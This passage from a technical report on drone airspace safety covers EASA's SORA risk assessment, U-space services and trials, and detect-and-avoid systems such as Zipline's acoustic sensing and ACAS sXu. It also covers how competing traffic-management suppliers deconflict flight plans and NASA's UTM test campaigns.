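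In step 5 the operator may argue for a lower class, for example by flying only at quiet hours or showing that local traffic is lighter than the class assumes. Step 6 sets the detect and avoid (DAA) performance required for the resulting class. Class a has no DAA requirement. Class b needs only simple equipment that helps the pilot notice traffic, which the drone can mostly avoid by descending quickly. Class c needs the kind of equipment aviation already uses, and class d may require a system built to a recognised DAA standard. An operator who posts observers along the route can skip these requirements.

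Step 7 combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. A higher SAIL sets a stricter limit on how often the crew may lose control and requires the operator to supply more proof.

| Air risk class | Ground class 2 or less | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
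| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The example operation has a ground risk class of 5 and an air risk class of ARC-c, which puts it at SAIL IV. Small changes to the operation can change its SAIL and the evidence required for the drone's design.

| Version of the operation | Ground class | Air class | SAIL | Proof of the design |
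|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: light drone over a suburb | 6 − 1 = 5 | c | IV | Report from EASA |
| Parachute added | 6 − 2 = 4 | c | IV | Report from EASA |
| Parachute added, and crewed traffic shown to be rare | 4 | b | III | Designer's declaration |
| Heavier drone that could break through a roof | 6 | c | V | Type certificate |
| Light drone, but the route crosses one dense city block | 7 − 1 = 6 | c | V | Type certificate |
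| Light drone over small farms only, no mitigation | 4 | b | III | Designer's declaration |

The parachute alone does not lower the SAIL, because air risk class c keeps the operation at SAIL IV regardless of the ground risk. The ground risk table does not include weight, but extra weight can disqualify the operation from the one-point reduction for sheltering. The operator must use the highest population density along the route, so a single dense block raises the score of the whole route. If the drone flew around that block, the company could therefore avoid needing a type certificate.

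### What the operator must prove, and to whom

Step 8 deals with a drone that escapes its planned area altogether. The operator calculates how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres here, and estimates the average population density within that distance. The operator also checks for large crowds within a kilometre. The results determine how reliable the containment function, which stops a runaway drone, has to be.

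A lower SAIL can make this step harder, because it allows more frequent losses of control. Near a stadium holding 50,000 people, the example drone would need only a low level of containment at SAIL IV, but a high level at SAIL II.

Step 9 lists 17 operational safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link, recovery from human error and limits on weather. EASA grades each by robustness, which combines how well a measure reduces risk with how sure anyone can be that it does. The weaker of the two decides the grade, so an excellent parachute with poor evidence counts as a poor one. The levels of proof are:

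- Low: the operator declares that it meets the objective, and the authority may ask for evidence later.
- Medium: the operator also submits the evidence, unless it followed a method that EASA has published.
- High: the authority, or a body acting for it, verifies the evidence before approval.

Counting the grades in EASA's list shows how steeply the burden rises.

| SAIL | No proof required | Low | Medium | High |
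|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| VI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

In step 10 the operator gathers the claims and evidence into one file for the national authority.

National authorities assess operators and crews, but under EU law EASA is responsible for aircraft designs. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out when EASA must review a design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept declarations from the designer. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report, in which EASA confirms that the design meets the SORA requirements. At SAIL V and VI, the designer needs a type certificate. A design verification report is also required at any SAIL if the operator claims the high level for containment or for a device that softens the impact.

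Flight-test hours can prove the design only up to SAIL III. The rough calculation above suggests why. Over the example suburb, a drone with both sheltering and a parachute could lose control once in 1,000 hours and still meet the target. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. It takes 30,000 hours with sheltering alone and 300,000 with neither. At SAIL IV, EASA therefore wants to examine the design as well. But the FAA accepted a long run of failure-free flights as the main evidence for the M2, a drone meant for cities.

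None of the 17 objectives is specific to learned components, for which EASA is drafting separate guidance. Up to SAIL III, a neural network that finds landing spots could therefore enter service based on its designer's declaration, although the authority can ask for the supporting evidence.

### The case for judging the operation, and the objection

The main argument for this approach is that the same drone can be a serious danger over a city but almost none over farmland. A type certificate covering both would require evidence that the farmland operator does not need. SORA also lets a company compare costs and choose how to reduce the risk, for example by adding a parachute, moving the route, flying at quieter hours or using a stronger design.

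The result depends on how accurately the operator describes the area. Census maps can miss people who are at work, which is why the FAA stopped tying test hours to population density. EASA instead lets authorities assign a high density to commercial and industrial areas, which operators can challenge with evidence for the hours when they actually fly. The density bands are also coarse. Suburbs with 4,900 and 5,100 people per km² score a point apart, which can decide whether a design needs a type certificate.

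A second objection is that national authorities apply the method unevenly. EASA reported that operators and authorities had found ambiguities in the previous version over nearly four years of use, and that leaving the text unchanged would lead to differences in practice. The new text still leaves authorities much discretion. They choose the population maps, may accept extra mitigations and decide how much credit to give them, and may raise the air risk class. States still differ on which airspace is empty enough for air risk class a.

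EASA let each state decide how long to keep accepting applications under SORA 2.0 during the move to SORA 2.5, and recommended six months. Norway accepted them until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). SORA 2.0 was stricter in some cases, particularly on containment, so two companies planning identical flights could face different requirements in neighbouring countries.

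Inconsistency between national authorities is probably worst at SAIL III and below, where they decide how closely to examine a designer's declaration. From SAIL IV upward, EASA checks every design itself. EASA plans to collect statistics on the number of authorisations from each country, but these will not show whether two authorities would judge the same application alike. Testing that would require sending the same application to several authorities.

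### U-space: services for crowded airspace

SORA covers collisions with crewed aircraft but leaves collisions between two drones to a future version. For areas with many drones, the EU has a separate system called U-space, its form of UAS traffic management (UTM). Under a regulation published in April 2021, a state may designate a block of airspace as U-space after assessing its risks. Drone operators there must use digital services from a certified provider. *For drone operators*, a guide from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), lists the exceptions, including military flights, model aircraft and open-category drones under 250 grams.

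Four services are mandatory:

- Network identification shares each drone's identity and position during flight.
- Geo-awareness tells operators about restricted zones and other limits on where they may fly.
- Flight authorisation checks a planned flight against other plans and the restrictions before take-off, which is a form of strategic deconfliction.
- Traffic information alerts operators to other aircraft near their drone.

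States can add weather information and conformance monitoring, which warns when a drone departs from its authorised plan. *U-space implementation in Europe*, by the aviation consultancy Egis (2026), explains how crewed aircraft stay clear of the drones. In controlled airspace, air traffic control can temporarily close part of the U-space to drones. In uncontrolled airspace, crewed aircraft have to make themselves electronically visible.

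U-space can also ease SORA's requirements, because EASA counts it among the airspace structures that can lower an operation's air risk class. If a U-space over the example suburb lowered the class from c to b, the drone with a parachute would drop from SAIL IV to SAIL III, and its designer would no longer need a report from EASA.

U-space service providers are certified by the authority of the state where they have their main place of business, or by EASA if they are from outside the EU. Applicants must show that they can deliver the services and that they meet the regulation's technical and organisational requirements. According to EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?*, a certified provider can work in any U-space airspace in the EU. According to Zoldi's *Approving UTM Services*, the FAA's interim approval of such services is a risk-based evaluation, not a certification.

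ANRA Technologies, which is based in Britain, received EASA's first certificate for a U-space service provider in May 2025 (McNabb 2025, *ANRA Technologies Becomes First EASA-Certified U-space Service Provider*). EASA's evaluation took almost two years (Warwick, *ANRA First Approved As EU-Wide U-Space Service Provider*). It covered the company's services, safety, cyber security, operational readiness and business continuity (Drone News Africa, *Europe's safety agency issues first ever UTM certificate*). Much of this concerns the company as an organisation. How its software works with competitors' software is a separate question.

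### The airspaces in use

In spring 2026 Egis counted one U-space airspace in operation, at San Salvo on Italy's Adriatic coast, which opened on 1 January 2026. *European Network of U-space Stakeholders* (Suomi and Borgna, 2025) describes it as uncontrolled airspace up to a height of 120 metres over a sparsely populated area of about 307 square kilometres. A single company, D-flight, supplies the four services and the common data they use. Amazon had planned drone deliveries there but withdrew before the opening, and the airspace is now used for experiments and emergency flights, according to Avion Tourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025). San Salvo has one provider and few drones, so it cannot be used to judge how well U-space keeps dense traffic apart or how competing providers work together.

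Zurich would be a harder test because the planned area, about 10 by 17 kilometres, lies inside the airport's controlled zone, where helicopters often fly low. FOCA's *Implementation of U-space in Zurich* (March 2026) gave the end of 2026 as the opening date. Much of the risk assessment was still qualitative in late 2025. Analysts had quantified four of the nine airspace hazard scenarios and part of a fifth, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Harmonized Skies 2025*.

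Several providers tested their services together in Zurich in November 2025. FOCA's *U-space Field Test V1 Report* (2026) concluded that U-space was not yet mature enough for widespread drone use. Each provider's services worked satisfactorily on their own, but exchanging data between providers was very difficult. Automated tests, which providers could repeat under the same conditions after every software change, were the only practical way to check that the systems worked together.

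Drone operators most wanted traffic information, which the test covered only partly. The service used only network identification, so it could show drones connected to U-space but not the helicopters that make Zurich's airspace risky. Operators got little use from geo-awareness and flight authorisation. They also complained of having to watch several screens and found the providers' prices unclear.

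FOCA still expects U-space to cut the time needed for a SORA approval by about 30%. That saving depends on operators' demand for the flights, and Egis reports that the European Commission blames the slow spread of U-space partly on limited demand for operations that need it and partly on delays in authorising them.

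## Avoiding crewed aircraft: Zipline's acoustic system and ACAS sXu

In the Zurich trial, drone operators did not have the positions of the helicopters that make the city's airspace risky. Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid unexpected traffic by looking out of the window, a duty US aviation calls "see and avoid", but this sometimes fails. In the United States, general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) has a mid-air collision about once in 4 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. That is about 160 times the rate for jet airliners. A drone flying BVLOS has nobody to look out for other aircraft, so it needs a DAA system.

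Zipline, an American company that delivers medical supplies and other goods, uses microphones on its drones to detect other aircraft. ACAS sXu, an FAA-funded collision avoidance system for small drones, uses positions from sensors to choose a manoeuvre. Zipline's system is in commercial use, but most of the evidence for it is private. The logic of ACAS sXu is in a published standard, but FAA officials say that adapting such systems to BVLOS drones is still at an early stage.

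### Detecting, tracking, deciding and manoeuvring

A DAA system first has to detect the other aircraft, called the intruder. Cooperative sensors pick up signals that the intruder sends, such as ADS-B. Non-cooperative sensors, such as cameras, microphones and radar, work even if the intruder sends nothing.

Tracking combines successive detections into an estimate of where the intruder is and where it is heading. The software compares each new measurement with its prediction and corrects the estimate. With several sensors, it must also work out which detections belong to the same aircraft.

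The deciding step predicts whether the two aircraft will come too close and chooses a response. It has to act early enough to prevent a collision but not so early that it reacts to every passing aeroplane. An unnecessary manoeuvre can steer the drone into an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it, which engineers call an induced collision.

Finally, the drone turns, climbs, descends or slows, then returns to its route. Airline pilots handle that return themselves. Katz and colleagues list automatic return as unfinished work, because a drone going back to its route can cause a new conflict.

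### How close is too close

The main US standard for DAA on small drones is F3442. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots. It applies to airspace where a drone meets a crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. If the authority agrees, a company can use the standard to show that its drone meets the intent of the see-and-avoid rule.

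F3442 defines two cylinders around the drone. The drone is no longer "well clear" when an intruder is within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, and a near mid-air collision occurs when the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) compares these cylinders with those for larger drones.

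Analysts count near collisions so they can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions would be an actual collision. The share is probably lower for small drones because of their size.

The risk ratio is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the system does not help, and a ratio of 0 means that it prevents every near collision. Analysts calculate a similar ratio for losing well clear. F3442 sets separate limits for intruders that broadcast their position and for those that do not. The 2023 edition has these limits:

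| Intruder | Highest risk ratio, near mid-air collision | Highest risk ratio, loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does not broadcast | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The ratio applies to the whole chain from sensor to manoeuvre. Suppose the sensors detect 90% of intruders in time and the avoidance logic leaves a risk ratio of 0.1 against those. The 10% that the sensors miss are as dangerous as if the drone had no system. The ratio for the whole system is therefore

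0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

This system would meet the limit for intruders that do not broadcast but narrowly fail the one for those that do. In general, if the sensors detect a share d of intruders and the logic leaves a ratio r, the total is

R = (1 − d) + d × r.

With r = 0.1, the sensors must detect about 78% of intruders that do not broadcast to reach a risk ratio of 0.30, and about 91% of those that do to reach 0.18. Even with perfect avoidance logic, they would have to detect 70% and 82%, so a better algorithm cannot make up for a sensor that falls below those rates. The share d must be measured over encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision. A microphone that hears 95% of all passing aircraft but misses most of those approaching head-on would have a d well below 95%.

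The number of near collisions that remain depends on the amount of traffic as well as the risk ratio. Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, reported that Zipline is seeking approval for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson. If, for illustration, one flight in a million would end in a near collision when drones ignored other aircraft, there would be one about every 8 days at that volume. A risk ratio of 0.30 would lengthen the interval to about 26 days, and 0.18 to about 43.

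### How Zipline's drones hear aircraft

Zipline's Sparrow is a fixed-wing drone that flies 300 to 400 feet above the ground and drops parcels by parachute. Zipline estimates that about 30% of the small private aircraft in this airspace do not transmit their position (*Zipline*, 2023, republished by sUAS News).

Zipline first tried other sensors. A radar or lidar (laser-ranging) system with enough range in every direction would have weighed more than the drone. Cameras struggled to detect aircraft at even half the distance that microphones could, and they performed worse in cloud.

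Microphones on a drone flying at 60 mph mostly pick up wind. Zipline's engineers tried dozens of designs and chose eight long, thin microphones, shaped like drinking straws, along the wing. The software then separates aircraft from wind noise by a method called beamforming. Sound from one source reaches each microphone at a slightly different time. For two microphones a distance s apart, the delay is

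s × cos θ / c,

where θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction of the sound, and c is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. If the microphones are a metre apart and the sound comes from 60 degrees, the delay is about 1.5 thousandths of a second.

In the simplest form of beamforming, the software tries many directions. For each, it shifts the eight recordings by the matching delays and adds them. Sound from that direction lines up and reinforces, while wind noise differs between microphones and partly cancels. Ideally, eight microphones improve the ratio of signal power to noise power eightfold.

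Machine-learning models trained on recordings then recognise the sound of aircraft such as propeller planes. The delays give the aircraft's direction but not its distance, so a tracker keeps many guesses about its position, heading, speed and type. Over a few seconds, the tracker discards guesses that fit new sounds poorly, and the remaining guesses cluster around the aircraft. The drone can then stay on course, move away or return home.

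The system can detect aircraft up to two miles away in all directions, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*, and the drones also use ADS-B. The time sound takes to travel shortens the warning. If a small aeroplane approaches head-on at 120 knots, its sound takes almost 9 seconds to reach the drone from two miles away, and the gap closes by nearly half a mile in that time. The drone then has about 28 seconds before the two meet, and about 21 seconds before it is no longer well clear. If the first sound it detects comes from one mile away, it has 14 and 7 seconds. The drone has to track the aeroplane, decide what to do and turn within that time.

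Fast aircraft tend to be louder, which helps because they leave less time to react. Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft* explains that gliders and balloons are hard to hear. US rules also exempt many of them from carrying ADS-B, so a drone that relies on sound and ADS-B may miss them.

### How ACAS sXu chooses a manoeuvre

Airliners have carried a collision avoidance system called TCAS since the 1990s. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines, and if they would soon come too close, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about eightfold (a risk ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.02) if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions.

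TCAS depends on a large set of hand-written rules, and changing one can have effects that are hard to predict. TCAS also produced many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew. In the 2010s the FAA therefore began funding ACAS X, a family of successors that includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small ones.

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of costs. Each entry gives the expected cost of one action in one situation, and the system picks the action with the lowest cost. The table for climbs and descents describes a situation by the height difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. A similar table for turns uses distance, angles and horizontal speeds. The first table reduces all horizontal motion to a single time, and the second does the same for vertical motion,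 which keeps both small enough to compute.

Engineers set a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. They also specify the probability of each possible next situation, since the intruder may speed up or turn at random. A computer then uses dynamic programming to fill in the table, working backwards from the moment of closest approach.

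An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a manoeuvre a penalty of 20. In a late situation, holding course leads to a near collision 10% of the time, for an average penalty of 100. Manoeuvring reduces that chance to 1%, so its average penalty is 10 + 20 = 30, and manoeuvring is better. One step earlier, the intruder has a 60% chance of drifting clear and a 40% chance of leading to the late situation, so waiting has an average penalty of 0.4 × 30 = 12. Manoeuvring at once leaves a 0.5% chance of a near collision, for an average penalty of 5 + 20 = 25. Waiting is better at this step because the drone can still manoeuvre later. The computer finds such delays without anyone writing a rule for them.

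Sensor noise prevents the system from knowing the exact situation in flight, so it weights the costs by how likely each situation is. If the late situation in the example has a 10% probability and otherwise the intruder is harmless, waiting costs 10 and manoeuvring costs 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the drone waits. At a probability of 70%, waiting costs 70 and manoeuvring 27, so the drone manoeuvres. With several intruders, the system chooses the action whose worst result against any of them is least bad. The tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have tried compressing them into neural networks.

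DO-396, the ACAS sXu standard from the US standards body RTCA, adapts this logic to small drones. It allows gentler climbs and descents than the airliner version and adds turns. A drone must receive ADS-B, and where it may meet aircraft that do not broadcast, it must also have a non-cooperative sensor. Parts of the system may run on the ground if the designer addresses the risk of a lost link. The software treats terrain and buildings as stationary aircraft but gives real aircraft priority, since hitting the ground is less serious than hitting an aeroplane. DO-396 also proposes a way for small drones to avoid each other.

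F3442 and DO-396 both assume that the crewed aircraft will not react. The committees reasoned that a pilot is unlikely to see so small a drone, and the standards forbid the drone to transmit a transponder or ADS-B signal, so the drone alone must give way. Two aircraft that manoeuvre without coordinating can be in more danger than if only one moves. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew descended in line with its own TCAS advisory. Riedel warns that bright strobe lights on a drone could undermine the assumption, because a pilot who sees the drone may also turn.

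### Simulated encounters and flown ones

Near collisions are too rare to measure a risk ratio from real flights, so companies simulate each encounter twice, once with the DAA system and once without. The encounters come from a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other. For ACAS X, developers built the model from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. The model draws starting positions and speeds, then moves both aircraft forward step by step. Some versions represent aircraft under air traffic control, whose paths depend on each other, and others represent aircraft that fly independently.

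Drones have less traffic data than crewed aircraft, so modellers of small drone flights use maps of infrastructure, and for new kinds of aircraft they may have to rely on expert judgement. An error in the resulting model would distort the risk ratio however many encounters they simulate.

Near collisions can be rare even in simulation. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, a computer would need to simulate billions of encounters to estimate the rate. So engineers make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and give each one less weight in the estimate. They also use a learning program that searches for the most likely ways the system could fail.

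Tuning the logic of ACAS X took 15 months. The team alternated between measuring its performance in simulation and adjusting its costs, by hand or by automatic optimisation. A system tuned this way may fit the encounter model better than it fits real traffic. Outside specialists have therefore evaluated the logic, which they can do because the ACAS X standards include it as computer code.

In a company account republished by sUAS News, Zipline's engineers describe running "millions of scenarios" with varied wind, terrain, routes and traffic. They also flew tens of thousands of encounters with aircraft flown by hired pilots. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, refers to billions of simulated flight hours, but that figure covers the whole ACAS X family, not sXu alone. *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2018) reported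 the first test flights of ACAS sXu, in Rome, New York, in 2018. The best-documented flight count in the family is for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, whose team flew 279 scripted encounters in two campaigns.

The team used these 279 flights to correct the simulator, collect pilots' opinions of the alerts and find faults. The flights were not intended to establish a risk ratio and could not have done so. For safety, the team flew only encounters in which the aircraft always stayed safely apart. Airline pilots then used ACAS Xa in ordinary service for nine months, after which the developers changed its traffic alerts and its tracker.

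For a small drone, flight tests can check three inputs to the simulation:

- Sensor range. The team compares the distance at which the sensor first picked up the aircraft with the aircraft's recorded position. Engine type, wind, background noise and direction of approach can all change the result.
- Latency, the delay between an event and the drone's response. A simulator that leaves out two seconds of processing overstates the warning time by two seconds.
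- False alarms. Birds, traffic noise and distant aircraft can trigger manoeuvres, and ordinary flying shows how often.

Zipline's many flown encounters help measure detection. If a sensor detects 900 aircraft in 1,000 encounters, the true detection rate is probably between 88% and 92%. With avoidance logic that leaves a ratio of 0.1, the whole system's ratio would be between 0.17 and 0.21, which spans the 0.18 limit. With 10,000 encounters and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to about 0.185 to 0.195, enough to show that the system fails. This works only if the hired aircraft and their approaches are typical of what the drone will meet, because even 10,000 encounters with one type of helicopter would provide little evidence about ultralights.

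Zipline also ran the system on delivery drones before letting it steer them. The software chose manoeuvres that the drones did not carry out, and the team later checked whether each choice was right. This is an easy way to count false alarms, but it is worse at revealing missed aircraft, because an aeroplane that neither broadcasts its position nor is picked up by the microphones leaves no record on the drone. The hired pilots' flights are important for finding these misses because the team knows where those aircraft were.

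Results for one drone do not necessarily apply to another. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) reports tests of three airborne sensors for Transport Canada and concludes that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment of the risk ratio. A new propeller can drown out the sound of other aircraft, and a new wing can block a camera's view. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) cleared deliveries around Dallas by Zipline's newer drone, Platform 2, on environmental grounds, but the drone would need its own risk ratio assessment.

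### What the FAA approved for Zipline

On 18 September 2023 the FAA (2023) authorised Zipline to deliver packages around Salt Lake City with the Sparrow, beyond the operator's sight and without visual observers, who watch the sky for other aircraft from the ground. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights* reported that the approval also covered Bentonville, Arkansas. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc* (2023), Zipline had asked for relief from six provisions, including Section 91.113, which contains the see-and-avoid duty.

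The FAA gave Zipline a summary grant, which it uses when a petition closely resembles one it has already approved. It found that its reasons for exempting UPS and Matternet also applied to Zipline. That reasoning makes sense for the legal question of whether such flights can be in the public interest, but it is weaker evidence about Zipline's microphones, because the UPS and Matternet exemptions involved a different drone, the M2.

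The FAA worked with Zipline to test the Sparrow's onboard systems and safety processes, then judged that the drone could fly safely without observers, FreightWaves reported. Zipline developed the acoustic system over five years and says it worked closely with the agency. It soon completed what it called the first US drone flight BVLOS without observers, using its DAA system instead, according to FLYING's *Zipline Flies Without Ground Observers Under ‘Holy Grail’ of Drone Approvals*.

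ALPA and the National Agricultural Aviation Association opposed the exemption because they had not seen enough data to support Zipline's safety case. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, supported it. An independent group could test the logic of ACAS sXu from the published standard, but it would need Zipline's recordings and trained models to test the acoustic system. Zipline has a commercial reason to keep these private. SARA, a California firm with its own acoustic DAA system, has sued Zipline for patent infringement.

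Unlike the M2 and the EH216-S, the Sparrow has a learned component in a safety function that the FAA relied on when it allowed flights without human observers. The FAA approved particular operations, not the neural networks themselves, and set no general test for training data or for sounds unlike those in training. The drones' ADS-B receivers and planned routes also reduce the risk, so the approval does not depend on the microphones alone.

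### Why most drones still rely on ADS-B

Few operators have gone as far as Zipline. In its February 2026 review, the GAO found that every available type of sensor appeared in at least one approved BVLOS waiver, although most waivers relied on ADS-B. The formula for the risk ratio shows the limit of this approach. If 30% of aircraft do not broadcast and the avoidance logic leaves a ratio of 0.1 against the rest, the ratio across all traffic is

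0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

Against silent aircraft alone, the ratio is 1. Adding a sensor that detected 80% of them would lower that ratio to 0.28, and the ratio across all traffic to about 0.15. Operators can instead fly where silent aircraft are rare, but their safety then depends on knowing the local traffic.

The GAO interviewed about two dozen organisations, too few to represent their industries. Drone groups considered ADS-B the most effective technology for avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position. It works at a range of several miles and gives the other aircraft's speed, which helps in choosing a manoeuvre. They objected to requiring a second sensor partly because it adds weight, and a heavier drone would do more damage in a collision. The committees behind the DAA standards treat any collision with a crewed aircraft as fatal, whatever the drone weighs, which weakens this argument.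 If they are right, preventing a collision matters far more than reducing the damage. The argument is stronger for a very light drone that an aeroplane might survive hitting.

General aviation groups wanted every drone to detect both kinds of aircraft, and considered ADS-B with a second sensor the safest approach. FAA officials agreed that another sensor would help if someone jammed or faked satellite signals. Research groups were more cautious about the alternatives because microphones pick up wind and road traffic, cameras confuse birds with aircraft, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move.

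Private pilots could solve part of the problem by broadcasting their position, and their associations encourage it. Some pilots refuse because they fear the authorities would use the signals to enforce noise rules. Gliders and ultralights often have no electrical system to power the equipment. The FAA has tested cheap portable transmitters for them, but the signal can weaken depending on the aircraft's structure and on where and how the pilot mounts the device in the cockpit. Under the FAA's proposed BVLOS rule, drones that broadcast their position would have right of way over aircraft that do not, which pilots' groups dispute.

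Officials at the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told the GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable solution. It misses aircraft that are not transmitting. The FAA also generally forbids small drones to transmit ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Pilots therefore cannot use it to see drones, and a drone and a crewed aircraft cannot coordinate their manoeuvres as two airliners with TCAS can.

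The FAA wants a new technology that lets all aircraft exchange their positions, and expects its first parts around 2035. The GAO found that the agency had not specified who would develop it, what it would cost or which technical milestones it had to reach. The FAA's roadmap for DAA runs to 2030 but contains no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and approving waivers.

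The GAO recommended that the FAA begin specific actions with clear roles, estimated costs and milestones, and the department agreed. Congress has asked for a plan for the future airspace by May 2027. ASTM has begun drafting a separate standard, *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, for drones that detect only aircraft that broadcast. The new standard's risk criteria may differ from those in F3442.

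## Traffic management for drones: from NASA's field tests to North Texas

Zipline's microphones and ACAS sXu mainly protect crewed aircraft, and avoiding other drones is a separate problem. Small drones may not transmit ADS-B, so one delivery drone cannot detect another the way it detects an aeroplane. Competing companies have begun delivering over the same suburbs. Their main protection against collisions between drones is strategic deconfliction, which removes overlaps between planned flights before take-off.

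NASA led the early research on drone traffic management (UTM). *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) describes the three layers of NASA's concept for preventing collisions. The first, strategic deconfliction, removes conflicts between flight plans before takeoff. The second keeps aircraft apart during flight, and the third prevents a collision at the last moment. The service that the FAA has accepted in North Texas provides only the first layer.

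### One conflict, step by step

The ASTM standard F3548-21 specifies how competing companies that run drone traffic management software exchange flight plans. These companies are called UAS service suppliers, and a drone operator can hire one or act as its own. Suppose a parcel company uses supplier X, a restaurant delivery company uses supplier Y, and both want to fly a drone across the same street at about 14:03.

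The parcel company chooses a route and a time, and supplier X turns them into an operational intent, a chain of airspace blocks that each have a start and end time. The block over the street might be 60 metres wide, span altitudes from 80 to 110 metres, and last from 14:02:00 to 14:03:30. The drone has to stay inside its blocks for at least 95% of its flight time. Smaller blocks leave more room for other flights but are harder to stay inside.

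Supplier X must then find out who else will be there, so it queries the Discovery and Synchronization Service, a shared index of which suppliers manage flights in an area. The index does not hold the full plans, so X learns only that Y has a flight nearby and requests the details from Y directly. Every request must carry an electronic pass from an authorisation server, which keeps outsiders from reading or changing plans.

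Each plan in the index has a version code that changes whenever the plan does. To register its own flight, X must send the current codes of all nearby plans, and the index rejects the request if a code is missing or out of date. Without this rule, two suppliers could check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both approve a flight through it.

Next, X compares the blocks. Two blocks conflict only if they overlap on the map, in altitude and in time. The restaurant drone has reserved the street from 14:03:00 to 14:04:00, between 90 and 120 metres. The two plans therefore overlap by 20 metres of altitude for 30 seconds, so X cannot accept the parcel flight as planned.

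Under F3548-21, the supplier and the operator choose the solution. The parcel drone could leave two minutes later, cross below 90 metres or take another street. X checks and registers the new plan, which is then "accepted". It becomes "activated" when the drone is ready to take off.

If Y later registers an urgent medical delivery with a higher priority, X must warn the parcel company, which has to plan around the delivery. Under the standard, the aviation authority sets the priority levels and decides whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the flight registered first takes precedence.

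Supplier X can also monitor the flight. If the parcel drone leaves its blocks, X marks the flight as nonconforming, or as contingent if the operator cannot get it back on plan. X then adds blocks covering where the drone might be and sends them to suppliers with flights nearby, within five seconds in 95% of cases. In aggregate conformance monitoring, an operator's recent flights are checked after they have ended, and the operator is warned if they fell short of the 95% conformance requirement.

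That requirement limits what planning alone can achieve. If two plans do not overlap, the drones can collide only when at least one is outside its blocks. If each is inside 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are inside for

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

of the time. For the other 10%, the plans no longer guarantee separation. The chance of a collision is far lower, since most drones stray only a little and few neighbouring blocks touch. But a gust of wind can push two drones off course together, and then the five-second warning matters.

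### NASA's four test levels

NASA tested these ideas at four levels of difficulty. According to Aweiss, Owens and colleagues in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) National Campaign II*, a level was harder if it involved more people living below, more people and property on the ground, more crewed aircraft nearby and more drones in the air. GCN (2015) reported after the first tests that Level 1 covered rural work such as farming, firefighting and inspecting infrastructure.

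| Level | Setting | Main tests | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rural areas | 2015 and April 2016 | Simple rural flights |
| 2 | BVLOS over sparsely populated land | October 2016; May to June 2017 in six states | About 30 drones and six suppliers in 2017 |
| 3 | BVLOS over moderately populated areas | March to May 2018 in six states | 30 partner organisations, 11 kinds of use |
| 4 | Cities | Reno in June 2019, Corpus Christi in August 2019 | 35 organisations, seven suppliers, ten drone models |

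The 2017 campaign was the first in which several companies, including Google and Amazon, acted as suppliers. They exchanged information through a central NASA system. Only two of the six sites had more than one supplier, so most flights did not test whether competitors' software worked together. The 2018 flights showed that the basic concept was feasible over moderately populated areas, according to *Flight Demonstration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)* (Aweiss, Homola and colleagues, 2019).

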